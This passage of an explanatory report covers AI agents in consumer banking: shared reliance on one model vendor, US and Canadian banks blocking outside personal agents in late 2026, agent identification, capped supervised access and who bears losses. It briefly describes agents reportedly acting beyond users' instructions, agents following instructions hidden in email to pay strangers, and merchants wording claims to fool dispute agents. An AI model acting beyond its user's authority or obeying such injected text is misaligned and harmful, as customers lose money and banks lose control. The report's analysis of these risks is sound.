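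Small firms may find that a large vendor will not change its standard terms, but they can still decide how much to let the agent do. An issuer that gets no logs and no notice could let the service draft decisions for its staff without giving it access to the refund tool.

### Many firms, one supplier

An issuer can manage its own dependence on a vendor but can do little about other issuers' dependence. Suppose ten issuers, each the size of the invented one, rely on the same model, and it fails. Each has three reviewers on duty and needs 29, so together they would need 260 more trained people in the same week. One issuer could probably borrow staff or move to another supplier, but all ten could not do so at once.

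Shared mistakes may be worse than shared outages, because an outage is obvious. If the model tended to misread one courier's delivery notes, customers of all ten issuers would lose the same kind of claim, and no issuer would look unusual compared with its competitors. A dishonest merchant who found wording that fooled one agent could try it on the other nine.

Concentration has advantages too. A large supplier can spend more on security than a small one, and a fault that one client reports gets fixed for all of them. Spreading the work over several vendors may also achieve less than it appears to, since two vendors can rent the same model or the same cloud computers. An issuer should ask which model and cloud provider its substitute uses before relying on it as a backup. Supervisors have to deal with the wider risk of many firms sharing a supplier, because only they can see how many firms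 depend on each one. DORA lets European authorities directly oversee suppliers they have designated as critical.

### Agents inside customers' accounts

A bank has no contract with the operator of a customer's agent. American banks faced this problem publicly in October 2026. Meta had launched a personal assistant called Muse AI in September, and other companies were adding personal finance tools, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

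In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 22 October that major banks were finding unauthorised outside agents in customers' accounts. "Unauthorised" mostly meant against the bank's rules. Customers had generally given the agents their login details and permission to use them, but most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents also telephoned call centres or seemed to act independently of their users' instructions. Bank executives called the situation horrifying.

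The evidence for rogue behaviour is thin. It comes from unnamed sources, and Mills does not say how many accounts were involved or report a confirmed loss. The same article reports that many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, so customers may have requested some of the "independent" actions. The banks' response is clearer, and several had acted before the article appeared. Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026) adds two firms' accounts of what they had seen.

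| Firm | What it did or announced in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Said it would keep outside agents out until it had built its own protective tools |
| Bank of America | Limited agents' access to deposits until it is clear who is liable for payments that AI authorises |
| Citi | Barred outside agents from logging in or making transactions |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocked outside agents, but said it had seen no rogue ones |
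| Charles Schwab | Blocked unauthorised agents, which its chief executive said were "not many" |

Some of Canada's largest banks had also disallowed outside agents by late October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026).

Customers could still let outside software look at their accounts. Mills reports that most American banks had allowed read-only access or were moving towards it, much as they already do for budgeting programs such as Quicken. Citi kept read-only access open for certain data-sharing companies. An agent could therefore tell a customer that she was paying for two music subscriptions, but she had to cancel one herself. Banks were also planning for the "day after" a serious incident, when they would need to secure accounts and quickly give customers their access back.

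### Telling an agent from its customer

A provider can declare its agent to a bank by registering with the bank and signing each of the agent's requests with a secret key. The bank checks each signature against the matching public key. This identifies the provider reliably, but anyone who wants an agent to pass as a person can leave the signature out.

Limited access tokens also require the customer's consent. The customer logs in on the bank's own page, without the agent, and chooses what the agent may do. The bank then gives the agent's provider a token, a long code that works only for those actions and only until it expires. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* describe a broadly similar arrangement for sharing data, in which the customer authorises the bank to share certain information with an outside company and can end the sharing later.

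Neither method works if a customer gives her agent her password. The bank sees a correct login and has no reason to ask who typed it. The agent can do everything the customer can do, the log records its actions as hers, and she can shut it out only by changing the password. Her agent would also pass the identity check in the dispute agent's rules.

That leaves behaviour as a way to detect agents. An agent may fill in a form in half a second, open pages in the same order every time or connect from a data centre, but one that works in the browser on the customer's own computer gives few such signs. False alarms are a problem here as well. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, 1,000 of them by agents, and its detector catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. It would flag 900 agents and almost 10,000 human customers. Locking all those accounts would be unreasonable,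 but the bank could reasonably ask each user to confirm the next payment on a trusted phone, though this check fails if the agent controls the phone too.

### Blocking or supervised access

The banks' security argument is based on how much a login exposes. An agent that reads its user's email can follow an instruction hidden there and act on it in her bank account. Some of the damage would be permanent. Under the May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement*, a customer could send up to $50,000 in one instant bill payment, which usually arrives within seconds. She could not cancel it, and the recipient did not have to return it. JPMorgan warned of thousands of rogue agents, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called letting in any outside agent "just too risky".

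Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. American current accounts pay 0.1% interest on average, while an agent could move idle cash to accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to a report by Apollo's chief economist that Albu describes. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn nothing, and paying 3% on it would cost them $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings. The banks themselves raised the movement of deposits with regulators. The worry is partly a public one, because banks fund their lending with cheap deposits, but customers have no obligation to provide them.

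Colliander (2026) points out in *Bankerna* that several banks are building their own AI assistants while tightening the terms for outside ones. However, Beliūnas (2026) reports in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* that some of the banks blocking agents are helping to design an official means of access for Meta's assistant. According to Albu, regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions.

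Both motives are probably real. Checking whether a bank admits an outside agent that meets the security standard it sets for its own assistant could separate them. A bank can easily defend blocking agents that log in with passwords, even if it profits from doing so. Permanently blocking every agent is harder to defend and would create an incentive to disguise agents as people.

Supervised access could cover most of what customers want. For example, a hypothetical token could let an agent read a customer's account and pay existing payees up to $200 in any seven days. She would have to approve larger payments and new payees on her phone, which fits Bank of America's view that a person should approve money leaving an account. If she checked her statement only once a month, a faulty agent could spend at most $1,000 before she noticed, instead of everything she has. The drawback is that the agent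 would have to ask her each time it moved her savings to get a better rate.

### Who bears the loss

American law settles only some cases. For bank accounts, the main text is Regulation E, the federal rule on consumers' electronic payments.

| What happened to a US consumer | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| She gave an agent her bank password, and it paid too much or paid the wrong person | She does, until she tells the bank that the agent may no longer act for her |
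| A criminal tricked her into giving the password to a fake agent | The bank, apart from a limited share if she reports it promptly |
| A criminal took over a genuine agent | Unsettled |
| A hidden instruction led a genuine agent to pay a stranger | Unsettled |
| An agent used her credit card for a purchase she did not want | She does, if the goods arrived as ordered |

Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised transfers, but a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access. The official commentary applies this even if that person, such as a relative, exceeds the authority the consumer gave. The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. An AI agent is neither, so a court would have to treat it as the consumer's own tool or treat the company that runs it as the person who was given access. The consumer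 would probably bear the loss either way. A consumer who stops using an agent should therefore tell the bank as well as change the password.

Several banks have changed their terms to cover customers' use of AI agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that, under terms that took effect on 24 November, the bank may treat an agent's requests as their own and may block some tools. According to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, the agreement itself is more explicit, treating such requests as authorised by the customer "without further verification" and making customers solely responsible for monitoring their agents. Citi's new terms hold the customer responsible even if somebody hacks the agent, according to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, which adds that PNC and Citizens have changed their terms too.

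Such terms may not always hold. Federal law does not let consumers sign away their rights under the statute behind Regulation E. If a court decided that a hacker's transfer through a hijacked agent was unauthorised, Citi could not use its clause to make the customer pay for it. The bank would reply that she enabled the transfer by sharing her password. Financial lawyers expect litigation over such questions, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies, and PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was asking whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers.

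European law offers a model for part of the problem. A company that starts payments from customers' bank accounts needs a licence and has to identify itself to the bank each time. If a payment was unauthorised, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. The customer does not have to work out whose software failed, but this rule does not help her if she authorised the agent and it made a bad choice.

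Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. The limit rarely helps someone who gave her agent the card, because the agent then had her authority to use it. Suppose it buys an $80 pair of shoes that she never wanted, and she disputes the charge because she honestly does not recognise it. The shoes arrived as ordered, but the dispute agent could easily mistake this for fraud and refund her at the merchant's expense. The issuer should ask on its dispute form whether she has let any software use her card.
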